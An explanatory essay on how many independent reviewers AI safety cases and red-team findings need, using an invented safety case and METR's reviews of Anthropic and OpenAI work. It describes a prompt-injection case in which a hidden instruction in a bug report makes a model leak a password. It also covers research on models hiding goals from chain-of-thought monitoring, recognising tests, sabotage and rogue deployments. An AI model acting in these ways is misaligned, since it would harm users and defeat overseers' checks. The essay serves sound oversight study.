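# How many independent reviewers AI safety cases and red-team findings need, and of what kinds

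## What reviewers check and what they can get wrong

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The practice comes from safety-critical engineering, where a certifying authority reads the case and decides whether to accept it. AI developers have recently begun writing safety cases, or documents close to them, about their own models. Google DeepMind has published one for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Anthropic publishes Risk Reports in which it argues that the danger from its models is low. Outside reviewers check some of these documents. They also check red-team findings, which are reported failures of a model or safeguard, produced by people or programs trying to make it fail.

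Barrett and colleagues (2026) spent about four person-months on a single round of comments on one published safety case, as described in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. It therefore matters whether a second or a fifth reviewer would find new flaws or mostly the same ones. There appears to be no controlled study that varies the number of reviewers on an AI safety case and counts the flaws they find. The closest evidence for safety cases in general is opinion. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) is an interview study of assurance cases, which make the same kind of argument about safety or any other quality. One participant calls a big open discussion between several reviewers and the case's authors the best route to confidence. That may well be right, but nobody in the study measured it. Most of the measurement comes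 from neighbouring fields such as software inspection, and applying it to AI requires some care about what counts as a flaw and what counts as a reviewer.

### A small safety case with two flaws in it

A safety case is usually laid out as claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement the author wants the reader to accept. Evidence is the test results, logs and records that bear on the claim. The argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to smaller claims, and from those to the main claim.

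Suppose a developer uses a model inside the company to write software, and wants to show that the model cannot cause severe harm there, meaning a single incident that costs more than $1 billion. The example is invented, though its top claim resembles the one DeepMind made for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Stripped to its bones, the case might look like this:

| Part of the case | What the developer wrote |
|---|---|
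| Top claim | The model, as we use it inside the company, cannot cause severe harm. |
| Argument | Engineers read all the code that the model writes, and they catch harmful code. Therefore the model cannot cause severe harm. |
| Claim about reading | An engineer reads every code change from the model before it runs. |
| Evidence about reading | Approval records for 90 days: 4,000 changes, and an engineer's approval on each. |
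| Claim about catching | Engineers catch harmful code changes from the model. |
| Evidence about catching | We told the model to hide harmful changes in its code 200 times. Engineers caught all 200. |

The last line is false. Anyone who opens the test log will find 12 runs in which the engineer approved the harmful change but an unrelated bug stopped it from running. The developer counted these as catches. The engineer actually caught 188 of the 200 harmful changes and missed roughly one in seventeen. This is a commission error, meaning a flaw in something that is present, such as a false statement or an invalid inference.

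The other flaw does not appear in the table. The model can also edit configuration files, which control how the company's live services behave, and no engineer reads those edits. Every sentence about reading code is true, but those sentences support the top claim only if the model can affect the live services solely through code, and the developer never wrote that assumption down. This is an omission error, in which the argument lacks something it needs, such as a hazard, an assumption or a piece of evidence.

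A reviewer can find the false count by checking it against a log. No sentence mentions the configuration files, so to notice that omission the reviewer must already know something about the company's systems or be in the habit of asking what else the model can affect. If the developer had written "the model can affect live services only through code", the omission would have become a false statement, and any engineer who knew the services could have caught it.

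METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, found both kinds of error in a single section of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. METR (2026) also objected that Anthropic's argument did not address the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

Reviewers give the author of a safety case what safety engineers call defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a claim, an inference or a piece of evidence in the case. "Twelve of the 200 catches were not catches" is a defeater aimed at evidence. "The model can edit configuration files that nobody reads" is aimed at the inference to the top claim. The author may be able to answer a defeater. For example, if the live services reject any configuration edit outside narrow limits, the developer can add that fact to the case and remove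 the doubt. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* reports that practitioners are unsure whether an answered defeater should stay in the argument, and that some worry leaving it there invites undue criticism from readers who don't know the technique.

In engineering, verification means checking that a system meets its specification, and validation means checking that the specification meets the real need. If the developer's specification is "an engineer approves every code change", the 4,000 approvals verify that the system meets it. Validation would mean checking whether a company that obeyed that rule perfectly would be safe from a billion-dollar incident, and because of the configuration files, it would not be. This distinction is separate from the one between commission and omission errors, since an omission can undermine verification as well as validation. Leaving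 out the approval records, for example, would have undermined verification.

### A red-team finding

A reviewer of a red-team finding starts from a reported failure instead of a claim of safety. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes red teaming as stress-testing specific safeguards, and distinguishes it from inviting experts to try a model on their own work and rate how much it helps.

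At the same invented company, a tester hides an instruction inside a bug report. The model reads it, follows the instruction, and posts a password to a public web page. The tester writes this up. Before anyone acts on the finding, somebody has to reproduce the failure, judge how bad it is, and work out why it happened.

To reproduce an attack, a reviewer needs the tester's exact text, the same version of the model and the same tools. The reviewer also needs to run the attack many times, because a model can respond differently to the same input. If the attack works 3% of the time, twenty attempts will all fail with probability 0.97^20, or about 54%, so a reviewer who stopped after twenty would reject a true finding more often than not.

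Severity depends on whether the password opened a test account or the payroll system, and whether an attacker would need to be an employee to file the bug report. The transcript doesn't show either. The cause is often the hardest part to establish. The model may obey instructions from any text it reads. A filter that blocks passwords in normal use may have been off in the test environment, in which case the tester has found a fault in the test. Or the model may have had permission to post publicly when it didn't need it. Each diagnosis calls for a different repair, and training the model to resist that one bug report probably fixes very little.

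People disagree about such judgements even when they share a rubric. *SkillSafetyBench* (2026) is a set of tests in which an attack reaches an AI agent through the add-on skills it uses. Three reviewers scored each of 155 test cases on six qualities, including whether the attack was realistic, and then chose to accept, revise or exclude the case. All three chose the same action for 93 cases, or 60%. In the other 62, two outvoted one, which is a lot of disagreement for a step that is easy to treat as clerical. These were prepared test cases, not reports from the field, and reviewers who agree can all be wrong. The 60% is also hard to interpret without knowing how often each reviewer chose "accept", because if they accepted nearly everything, much of the agreement could be chance.

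Reviewers of a safety case can use a confirmed finding directly. One reproduced success refutes a claim that the model cannot do something. Failed attacks give the claim only some support, and how much depends on how hard people tried and how varied their methods were.

### Missing real flaws and raising false ones

A review can go wrong by missing a flaw that exists or by raising one that doesn't. The measure for the misses is coverage: the share of the existing flaws that at least one reviewer finds. In symbols, if R is the set of real flaws in a document and F₁, F₂ and so on are the sets of real flaws that each reviewer finds, then

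coverage = |F₁ ∪ F₂ ∪ … ∪ Fₙ| / |R|

Suppose a safety case contains ten real flaws. Ana reports eight problems, of which four are real. Ben reports six, of which five are real, and three of those five are also on Ana's list. Together they find 4 + 5 − 3 = 6 real flaws, so coverage is 60%, up from 40% with Ana alone. They also send the developer five false alarms, four from Ana and one from Ben, assuming Ben's isn't also on Ana's list. Adding a reviewer can never lower coverage, but it also can't reduce the total number of false alarms unless someone checks the combined list and removes them.

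False alarms take up the developer's time and can lead the developer to change something that was fine. They are also hard to define. *Service Dependability with Continuously Revised Assurance Cases by Multiple Stakeholders* (2015) describes a computer service whose operators reviewed the developers' assurance case. The operators found defects in the evidence, but they also asked for so much more evidence that the developers could barely supply it, and the service's owner often had to mediate. The study doesn't establish whether the extra requests were false alarms or the developers had documented too little. It measures review by the number of revisions (ten for the review of the development work, two for the review of operations), but a document may be revised many times because it had more flaws to begin with or because its reviewers were fussier.

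Real flaws also differ in importance. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) rates each issue as minor, significant or critical according to how far it threatens the report's conclusion. A coverage figure that gives a vague sentence the same weight as a missing hazard can be high even when reviewers have missed the only flaw that mattered.

R is the hard part of the formula to estimate because nobody knows how many flaws a real safety case contains. Researchers therefore plant flaws and count how many are found. *Tampered ML* (2026) inserts a realistic flaw into an experiment design from a published machine-learning paper and tests whether AI models detect it. Human reviewers check the planted flaws. Each reviewer sees the original and altered designs side by side and picks the sounder one. Only then does the reviewer learn what the flaw was and rate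 it valid, ambiguous or invalid. This check is necessary because a planted flaw may turn out to be harmless, in which case failing to report it isn't a mistake.

Someone had to think of each planted flaw, so a high score on them is weak evidence that a reviewer would find hazards nobody has thought of. The original design may also contain errors its authors never noticed, and a reviewer who reports one will seem to have raised a false alarm.

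Reviewers sometimes miss problems because they never really get to the argument. *LLMs as Judges* (2025), a paper on automating the review of assurance cases, draws on older guidance to explain how this happens. People who write assurance cases assume that reviewers know the system as well as they do, so reviewers have to dig the argument out of the documents. This can lead to superficial rounds of review in which they mostly comment on presentation. Such a review still produces a list of comments, so it is hard to distinguish from any other without a close look.

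### One reviewer may be six people

A "reviewer" can be a person, a team or an organisation, and the count depends on which is meant. Anthropic gave one outside organisation, METR, employee-level access to its systems in October 2026, but six METR employees received company hardware and office space, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Barrett and colleagues were also six people, but their work would count as one review of DeepMind's case.

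This matters most when reading experiments. Suppose nine teams of three, working separately, together find 90% of the planted flaws in a document. That result is about 27 people in nine groups, not nine individuals. Nine individuals might do worse, because they have no colleagues to prompt new ideas. They might also do better than expected for a third as many people, because discussion can pull a whole team towards the first plausible worry. The nine-team result doesn't show which would happen, so a developer who hired nine people on the basis of it would be guessing.

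### Reviewing the argument or assessing the risk

Reviews also differ in the question the reviewer has agreed to answer. A reviewer of an argument checks whether the evidence and reasoning in the developer's document support its conclusion. An independent assessor starts from the risk, gathers evidence and builds a separate case for how large the danger is. METR does both kinds of work and keeps the two separate.

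Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked solely from Anthropic's internal report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, a narrow review that they call relatively lightweight. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* was much broader. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how they used and monitored them. METR chose its own question, which was whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It examined the agents' means, motive and opportunity, and concluded that they could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not make them highly robust.

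A reviewer can agree with a safety case's conclusion but find its argument inadequate. METR judged that the evidence in Anthropic's February 2026 report was inadequate to show that the risk from automated research was very low, and that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on that evidence alone. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. Anyone counting reviewers for and against a safety case therefore needs to know whether each one was judging the conclusion or the argument.

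An argument review takes fewer resources, and sometimes it is all that outsiders can do. Before releasing its gpt-oss models, whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI fine-tuned them to be as dangerous as it could make them, to estimate the worst that a malicious user might achieve. Few outside groups have the equipment to repeat that, so OpenAI asked assessors to criticise its methods and results, and changed the procedure in response. But a reviewer who works from the developer's document starts with the developer's list of hazards. In the invented case, a careful argument reviewer will probably correct 200 to 188 but may never learn of the configuration files. An assessor who begins by listing everything the model can touch is more likely to find them.

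In November 2026 METR published a review and an independent assessment of the same subject on the same day. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but adds that they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives METR's own estimate of how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR had about 11 weeks of internal data and interviews with staff. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, it concluded that the public Risk Report understated the acceleration, which someone with only that report could hardly have established.

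But an independent assessment is also an argument and can contain both kinds of error. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's co-founders, acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder for others to check.

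## Redundant review, duplicated effort and divided review

Suppose the invented developer hires Ana and Ben to review its safety case. Ana reads the claim that engineers catch harmful code and accepts the figure of 200 catches out of 200. If Ben then opens the test log behind that claim, he can find the 12 cases that were wrongly counted as catches. This is redundant review, meaning two or more reviews of the same matter, arranged so that one can catch what another misses. If Ben instead reads the same summary as Ana with the same checklist, he will probably accept the same figure. His review is then duplicated effort, a repeated review that would miss the same flaws as the first. The developer could also give Ana the claim about catching and Ben the claim about reading. This is divided review, in which each reviewer examines a different part, so each part has one reviewer.

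Review is divided when two reviewers check different claims. When they check the same claim, their reviews are redundant if the second reviewer could plausibly find what the first one missed. Otherwise, the second review is duplicated effort.

"The same claim" must be as narrow as "an engineer reads every code change before it runs", because almost any two reviews of an AI model overlap if the claim is simply that the model is safe. Whether a second reviewer is likely to catch a flaw the first missed also depends on the kind of flaw. People skip lines when they are tired, so Ben might catch a slip of Ana's even if he uses her checklist, and their reviews are redundant for slips. But if the checklist has no question about configuration files, neither of them is likely to ask about those files, however attentive they are, so their reviews are duplicated effort for that hazard.

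A second reviewer usually needs something the first lacked, such as the raw data, a different method or different people to question. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for AI developers, distinguishes two kinds of outside assessment. A confirmatory assessment checks how the developer did its own assessment and whether the conclusions hold up, while a robustness assessment applies independent methods. Two confirmatory assessments of the same document can easily duplicate effort, at least for hazards the document never mentions.

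A different weakness of divided review is that it can miss flaws in the reasoning that connects the parts. In the example, the two claims about engineers don't establish the top claim because of the unread configuration files. Ana and Ben can each do their part perfectly and still miss this, because neither is assigned to check whether the two claims together are enough. A developer who divides a review should probably assign someone to review the top-level argument as a separate part.

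### Landau's defence of overlap

Divided review takes less work and looks efficient because no reviewer repeats another's work. Martin Landau, an American political scientist, criticized this reasoning in *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969). He thought overlap between government agencies was a safety device, while reformers of public administration wanted to cut it as waste and give each function to a single agency.

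Landau began with an emergency landing he had been through as a passenger. Something had gone wrong with the rudder, and the pilot told him afterwards that he had made up for it with other features of the aircraft. Other equipment could do enough of the rudder's job that the pilot didn't need a second one. Landau saw the same principle in the United States Constitution, with its two legislative chambers, separate courts, and state governments alongside the federal one.

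The mathematics comes from reliability engineering and also applies to reviewers. Suppose a safety case rests on three claims, each claim contains one serious flaw, and a reviewer has a 90% chance of spotting the flaw in a claim she reads. If three reviewers take one claim each, they find all three flaws with probability 0.9³, or about 73%. If all three read every claim, they all miss a given flaw with probability 0.1³, or one in a thousand, so they find all three flaws 99.7% of the time.

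That is a large improvement, but it takes three times as much reading. The calculation also assumes that errors are independent, when in practice reviewers tend to miss the same things.

### Sagan's objection

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that extra safeguards can make a system less safe. After the attacks of September 2001, there was pressure to add guards at nuclear sites, but Sagan pointed out that guards can themselves steal nuclear material. If, for illustration, one guard in a thousand would help with a theft, a site with ten guards has about a 1% chance of employing at least one such person, and a site with a hundred has nearly a 10% chance. Guards may also be less watchful when they know others are watching, and managers who believe a site is well protected may take risks they would otherwise avoid.

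The space shuttle *Challenger* shows how such problems can combine. Each joint in its booster rockets had a primary rubber seal and a backup. In January 1986 some engineers warned that cold weather could stop the seals from working. The backup reassured managers, who went ahead with the launch, but the cold had stiffened both seals.

Two reviewers who rely on the developer's description of its own systems will both go wrong if that description is wrong. Either reviewer may skip the test log, assuming the other has read it. A developer that can cite four reviews might release a model more widely than it would with one, although this remains conjecture for AI developers.

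These are good reasons to arrange reviewers carefully, but they don't show that a second reviewer usually makes things worse. A shared cause of error can wipe out the benefit of a second reviewer, but she makes things worse only if she does some damage of her own. A guard can do that by stealing plutonium, whereas a safety-case reviewer can mostly do damage by leaking secrets or giving unearned reassurance. Diffused responsibility is also fairly easy to remedy by making each reviewer answerable for the whole of a claim and collecting her findings before she sees anyone else's.

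It is harder to stop extra reviews from encouraging a developer to take more risks. The developer can write down in advance its conditions for releasing a model, so that extra reviews don't become an excuse to loosen them, but somebody has to enforce those conditions. The danger is greatest when the developer misunderstands what the reviews covered. If four reviewers each examined a different quarter of the safety case, and the developer believes that every part was checked four times, it will be much too confident.

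### Two reviews of Anthropic's pilot report

In October 2025 Anthropic published a trial run of a safety case for its model Claude Opus 4. Anthropic defined sabotage as harmful actions that the model takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe, and concluded that the risk was very low but not completely negligible. It commissioned two reviews to pilot a possible future accountability process, one from its internal Alignment Stress-Testing team and one from METR (Anthropic, 2025).

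Both teams reviewed the same document and the same conclusion, so this was not divided review. Sam Bowman, the report's first author, writes in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* that the internal team had access to all the same information, checked the facts, did its own analysis of many of the results and wrote a critique. The team disagreed with some of the framing but agreed with the conclusion. METR received an unredacted draft, questioned Anthropic in writing and in calls, and asked it to complete a checklist of assumptions that the argument seemed to need.

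METR also agreed that the risk was low, but it raised three issues that it rated significant:

- Anthropic argued that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR replied that hiding a bad goal may not be a complex task. The model could have learned in training simply not to mention such a goal in its chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it answers.
- Anthropic relied heavily on tests of the model's behaviour. METR thought that the model might recognise a test and behave well for that reason, again without writing anything down, and that Anthropic had overstated how far it could rule this out.
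- Anthropic listed nine routes to catastrophe and rated how complex the model's actions would have to be on each. For two of them, sabotage of safety research and poisoning of the training data for future models, METR could not see how Anthropic had arrived at the rating.

METR also listed nine minor issues. For instance, Anthropic had treated the model's weakness to jailbreaks (prompts that get round its safety training) as evidence that it was unreliable at complex work, but METR thought the two were largely unrelated. METR also wanted more attention to the possibility that a model could steer a safety team towards the wrong research, rather than doing the right research badly.

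It would be useful to know how much of this the internal team had already raised. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) summarises the two reviews together, saying that both endorse its assessment of the risk, doubt the argument or evidence in places, and suggest improvements. It doesn't attribute particular doubts to either team, and METR's review doesn't mark which of its points the internal team shared. A developer that publishes two reviews could also list which findings appeared in both and which in only one. That list would help more than either review alone in deciding whether the second was worth having.

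METR's questions clearly led to one discovery. In its checklist, METR asked whether Anthropic had trained the model in ways that could make the chain of thought misleading. If developers penalise a model for writing down bad intentions, the model may keep the intentions but stop writing them down. Anthropic first answered that it had applied a negligible amount of such pressure. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the amount might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. Anthropic said there had been miscommunication inside the company, which became clear only because of METR's questions.

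This is one of the field's best examples of redundant review. METR had no better access than the internal team, and probably had worse access in most respects. It seems to have succeeded because it asked Anthropic to confirm an assumption explicitly. Once Anthropic had written the assumption down, someone could check it and find that it was wrong.

The published list understates what METR contributed. An earlier version of its review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and Anthropic dealt with many of them before publication. Anyone who judges reviewers by counting the flaws listed in their published reviews will therefore give the least credit to those whose advice the developer took.

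The two reviews were also not entirely separate, because Anthropic gave METR a draft of the internal review soon after METR began. That may have saved METR some work. But when something is missing from METR's list, a reader can't tell whether METR missed it or thought the internal team had dealt with it. Both teams also depended on information from Anthropic, the kind of shared cause that worried Sagan. For example, METR could not directly verify the company's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models.

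### METR's reviews of Claude Opus 4.6

In a March review of Anthropic's sabotage report for a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. Its main doubt was whether Anthropic's alignment assessment, the set of tests for bad behaviour, was sensitive enough. The model might have recognised the tests, and METR pointed to some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed. METR said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

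METR (2026) drew on outside research and its own measurement of how long a task the model could complete, as well as on Anthropic's document. Such evidence gives a second reviewer a chance of finding what the first one missed. However, METR had already objected in October 2025 that the model might recognise tests. Perhaps Anthropic hadn't solved this hard problem, but a reviewer who comes back year after year also brings the same worries, and a different organisation might have brought others.

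Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and sabotage, examined a version of the same model, Opus 4.6, but declined to give any formal assessment, according to its list of assessments, *Scheming research*. A developer can therefore engage two outside organisations and receive a verdict from only one.

METR's May 2026 review covered a different argument, Anthropic's case that Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk by automating research. METR (2026) accepted the conclusion but not the evidence for it. Much of the argument relied on a survey of how people inside Anthropic used the model. METR objected to the small sample, the coarse questions and Anthropic's framing of them. Its own earlier research had also shown that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers from such surveys.

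The March and May documents on Opus 4.6 cover different claims, so they are divided review. METR was the outside reviewer for both, and the second document provides no check on METR's judgement about sabotage. The two would still appear as separate entries in a list of outside reviews of the model.

### OpenAI's four assessors

In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of running their internal safety tests on each other's public models. Each company presumably tests its own models first, so the exchange gave the models a second, redundant examination with different tests.

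OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November 2026, announced an arrangement that is mostly divided review. OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce (a nonprofit research lab that studies how AI models behave) and Goodfire (a company that studies the computations inside them), whose staff will work with OpenAI's internal systems. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, from Transluce, gives Transluce's terms in detail. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Apollo's terms and OpenAI's description of each assessment at length on his blog, thezvi, and UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* adds more about Apollo's access.

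| Assessor | Scope | Time and staff | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Six people for four months | Selected models, training data and monitoring records; conversations with staff whom OpenAI selects | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
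| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, including failures that existing tests missed | First phase covers one training run; a broader assessment of monitoring awaits agreement | Versions of the model from that run, transcripts and monitoring records | OpenAI promises public reporting from the assessments in general |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December, with a longer follow-up planned for early 2027; OpenAI approves the staff | A handful of models, raw chains of thought, selected tests and safety case documents | Transluce controls the report, but OpenAI may request redactions, and results on internal-only models stay private |
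| Goodfire | Model internals during training, to find and fix unwanted behaviour | Interpretability researchers inside OpenAI | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers; Goodfire will also publish some |

Four organisations may sound like four checks. The picture changes when the rows are claims instead of organisations. Apollo has broken its own work into four claims, which use "subversion" for a model's covert attempts to work against its developer:

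| Claim or question | Outside assessor | Possible second assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Training did not reward subversion | Apollo | METR or Goodfire, if they examine the same training |
| Strong tests do not bring out subversion | Apollo | Transluce in part, since it examines OpenAI's tests |
| Models have not attempted subversion during internal use | Apollo | None |
| OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind subversion | Apollo | METR, if its monitoring assessment goes ahead |
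| The largest training run produced no misbehaviour that existing tests missed | METR | Apollo or Goodfire, if they examine the same run |
| OpenAI's alignment tests capture deception and similar behaviour | Transluce | None |
| OpenAI follows its own safety commitments | None | None |

None of these claims is certain to have a second outside assessor, because any overlap depends on details such as whether the models Apollo examines come from the training run METR studies. Dividing the work may be a reasonable use of a small number of skilled people, since it lets them cover more ground. OpenAI's own staff have also examined many of these matters, so an outside assessor is often the second reviewer if insiders count. But if Apollo wrongly concludes that no model has attempted subversion inside the company, none of the other three assessors is responsible for catching the error.

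The last row comes from Mowshowitz, who points out on thezvi that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope would be "less expansive" than METR's proposal.

The loudest criticism has been about access. In September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on Apollo's approved list contacts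 Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI recently fired argue, in statements on thezvi, that this structure makes it easy for the company to hide what it wants to.

OpenAI says the access is deep where it matters. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said assessors get some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use, which OpenAI chose for their relevance to key safety claims. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company's list, which includes source code, training data and discussions with the responsible researchers. A spokesperson told Boise State Public Radio that there are no standards yet for embedded assessment and that OpenAI expects to deepen the relationships over time. She also said assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't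 on the approved list.

The critics are right that the pledge has not been met. Transluce, which has good reason to be polite, writes that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. It is less clear how much protection is lost as a result. Sagan's point about guards gives OpenAI a fair reason to screen the people it lets in, since each one could leak secrets, but much less reason to choose which employees they may talk to. In 2025 OpenAI named protection against blind spots as a purpose of outside assessment, and Von Arx objects that employees are the people who tell an assessor what she has overlooked. An assessor who hears only from a selected group may inherit that group's blind spots. In that case, the outside assessment becomes partly duplicated effort rather than redundant review.

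The terms do contain some protection. Transluce will report which requests for access OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions, and the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive Transluce's full findings. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI's principles for assessors include a period for fixing findings before publication. This is sensible for a security hole, but it also means that the published reports may show fewer flaws than the assessors found, as happened with METR's review of the pilot report.

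### When exact repetition is useful

Sometimes a developer should pay for the same work twice. Suppose a tester reports that an attack works and the developer says it doesn't. To settle the dispute, a third person has to repeat the original attack exactly, on the same model, rather than try a different attack on a newer one. She also has to repeat it enough times. If the attack works 3% of the time, she needs 99 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

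Recounting is worthwhile for the same reason. METR found Anthropic's miscounted survey answer by rechecking results that Anthropic had already summarised. Asking someone else the same question can also help. After Anthropic had completed METR's checklist for the pilot report, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers. It managed only one interview before publication and noticed no substantial inconsistency. One interview is weak evidence, but the method is good because an employee who hasn't seen the official answer can't repeat it.

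A reviewer may also need to review a document again after the developer revises it. METR did this for both of its reviews of Opus 4.6, and each has one version for Anthropic's original text and another for the revised text. The second review can show whether a revision fixed the problem and whether it introduced a new error.

Repeating a test exactly won't expose a mistake in its procedure. If Ben reran the invented developer's test with the unrelated bug still there and the same rule for counting catches, he would probably get 200 out of 200 again. He would have to change the rule to find the error. He also wouldn't learn that the model can edit configuration files, however many times he ran the test.

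## Independence from the developer

Ben can change the rule for counting catches only if the developer lets him choose his own method. He also needs the time and money to rerun the test, and the freedom to report 188 after the developer has announced 200. A reviewer can have some of these and lack others, so "independent reviewer" covers very different arrangements. Safety engineers have had to define independence more exactly because their contracts and regulations depend on the definition.

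### What the engineering standards require

IEEE 1012 is a standard for verification and validation from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers. It divides independence into three kinds:

- Technical independence means that the reviewers did not help to build the system. They form their own understanding of the problem and use their own tools where they can.
- Managerial independence means that the reviewers answer to an organisation separate from the developer's. They choose what to examine, how and when, and they can report without the developer's approval.
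- Financial independence means that someone outside the development organisation controls the review budget, so the developer can't end an awkward inquiry by cutting off the money.

The standard then describes several arrangements that combine these kinds of independence to different degrees. "Classical" review has all three in full, and is usual where a failure could kill people. In "integrated" review, the reviewers keep their own managers and budget but work beside the developers to give them quick feedback, which somewhat reduces their technical independence. In "embedded" review, the weakest arrangement, the reviewers belong to the development organisation and mostly check that colleagues follow procedure. AI companies use "embedded" in nearly the opposite sense, for outsiders they let in. These outsiders are closest to IEEE's integrated reviewers, provided they control their own budget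 and reports.

IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic systems that protect people, such as the emergency shutdown of a chemical plant. An assessor must judge whether the system is safe enough, and the required distance between assessor and developer grows with the harm that a failure could cause:

| Worst consequence | Minimum independence of the assessor |
|---|---|
| Minor injury | Independent person |
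| Serious permanent injury, or one death | Independent person, or independent department if the system is new or complex |
| Several deaths | Independent department, or independent organisation if the system is new or complex |
| Very many deaths | Independent organisation |

An independent person has no direct responsibility for the work under assessment. An independent department is separate from the departments that did the work, and an independent organisation is separate in its management and other resources. A large firm can sometimes use a sufficiently separate part of itself instead of another company. The table was not written for AI models, but a claim that a model will not cause a catastrophe clearly belongs in the bottom row. METR would meet the requirement for an independent organisation when reviewing Anthropic's safety cases. Anthropic's own Alignment Stress-Testing team probably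 would not, unless its management and resources are much more separate than an ordinary team's.

Neither standard requires a second independent reviewer. IEC 61508 calls for "one or more persons" to carry out the assessment, and when the stakes are higher it requires more independence from the developer but not more reviewers. Both standards record what experienced engineers agreed on, which has some value but doesn't measure how many flaws an independent reviewer finds.

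### Does an outsider see more?

The usual argument for outside review runs roughly as follows:

1. The author of a safety case is biased towards its conclusion.
2. An outside reviewer does not share that bias.
3. A reviewer without the bias will see flaws that the author overlooks.
4. Therefore an outside reviewer finds more than the developer would find alone.

The claim that the author is biased is mostly right. A developer wants to use its model, and its staff have careers and often shares that depend on the company. In the invented safety case, bias makes the false count of 200 catches out of 200 more likely, because the developer hoped for that result and nobody had a reason to open the log. But the developer may have left out the configuration files because the person writing the case didn't know about them, and a neutral author could have done the same. Bias also varies within the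 company, and an engineer on the security team may be delighted to prove the safety team wrong. The claim therefore supports review by someone other than the author, which IEC 61508's independent person already provides, but it doesn't by itself show that the reviewer should come from outside the company.

An assessor from outside an AI company can still depend on it. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, list several ways this can happen. The assessor may rely on regular contracts from one client for its income. Its staff may still hold shares in a former employer, or hope for a job at the company they are assessing. They cite Arthur Andersen as a warning. The firm earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud.

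*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) reports a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own pollution auditors. For a randomly selected group of factories, auditors were instead assigned at random, drew their pay from a central fund and knew that others would recheck some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely than the ordinary ones to pass a factory falsely. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the difference came from who paid the auditors. A chimney reading is also far easier to recheck than an argument about an AI model. Still, the ordinary auditors came from outside the factories too, and that was not enough to make their reports honest.

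Refusing the developer's money removes only part of this dependence. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that METR has disclosed an incentive to maintain "a cordial relationship" with them, because it works with non-public models and uses company products for free. An evaluator that offends a developer could lose the access it needs. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies have all the bargaining power and can almost dictate terms.

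Some arrangements can partly reduce an evaluator's dependence on the developer. Miles Brundage runs the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that refuses cash from frontier AI companies but accepts free use of their models. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, he has suggested pooled industry funding, or a rule that "auditees can pay but not select" their auditor. Koivula and Tlaie point to an older approach. After a boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 businessmen founded an association that both inspected and insured boilers, and it grew into the TÜV inspection bodies. An inspector whose employer also insures the boiler has a good reason to look carefully. No comparable insurer seems to cover the work of today's AI evaluators.

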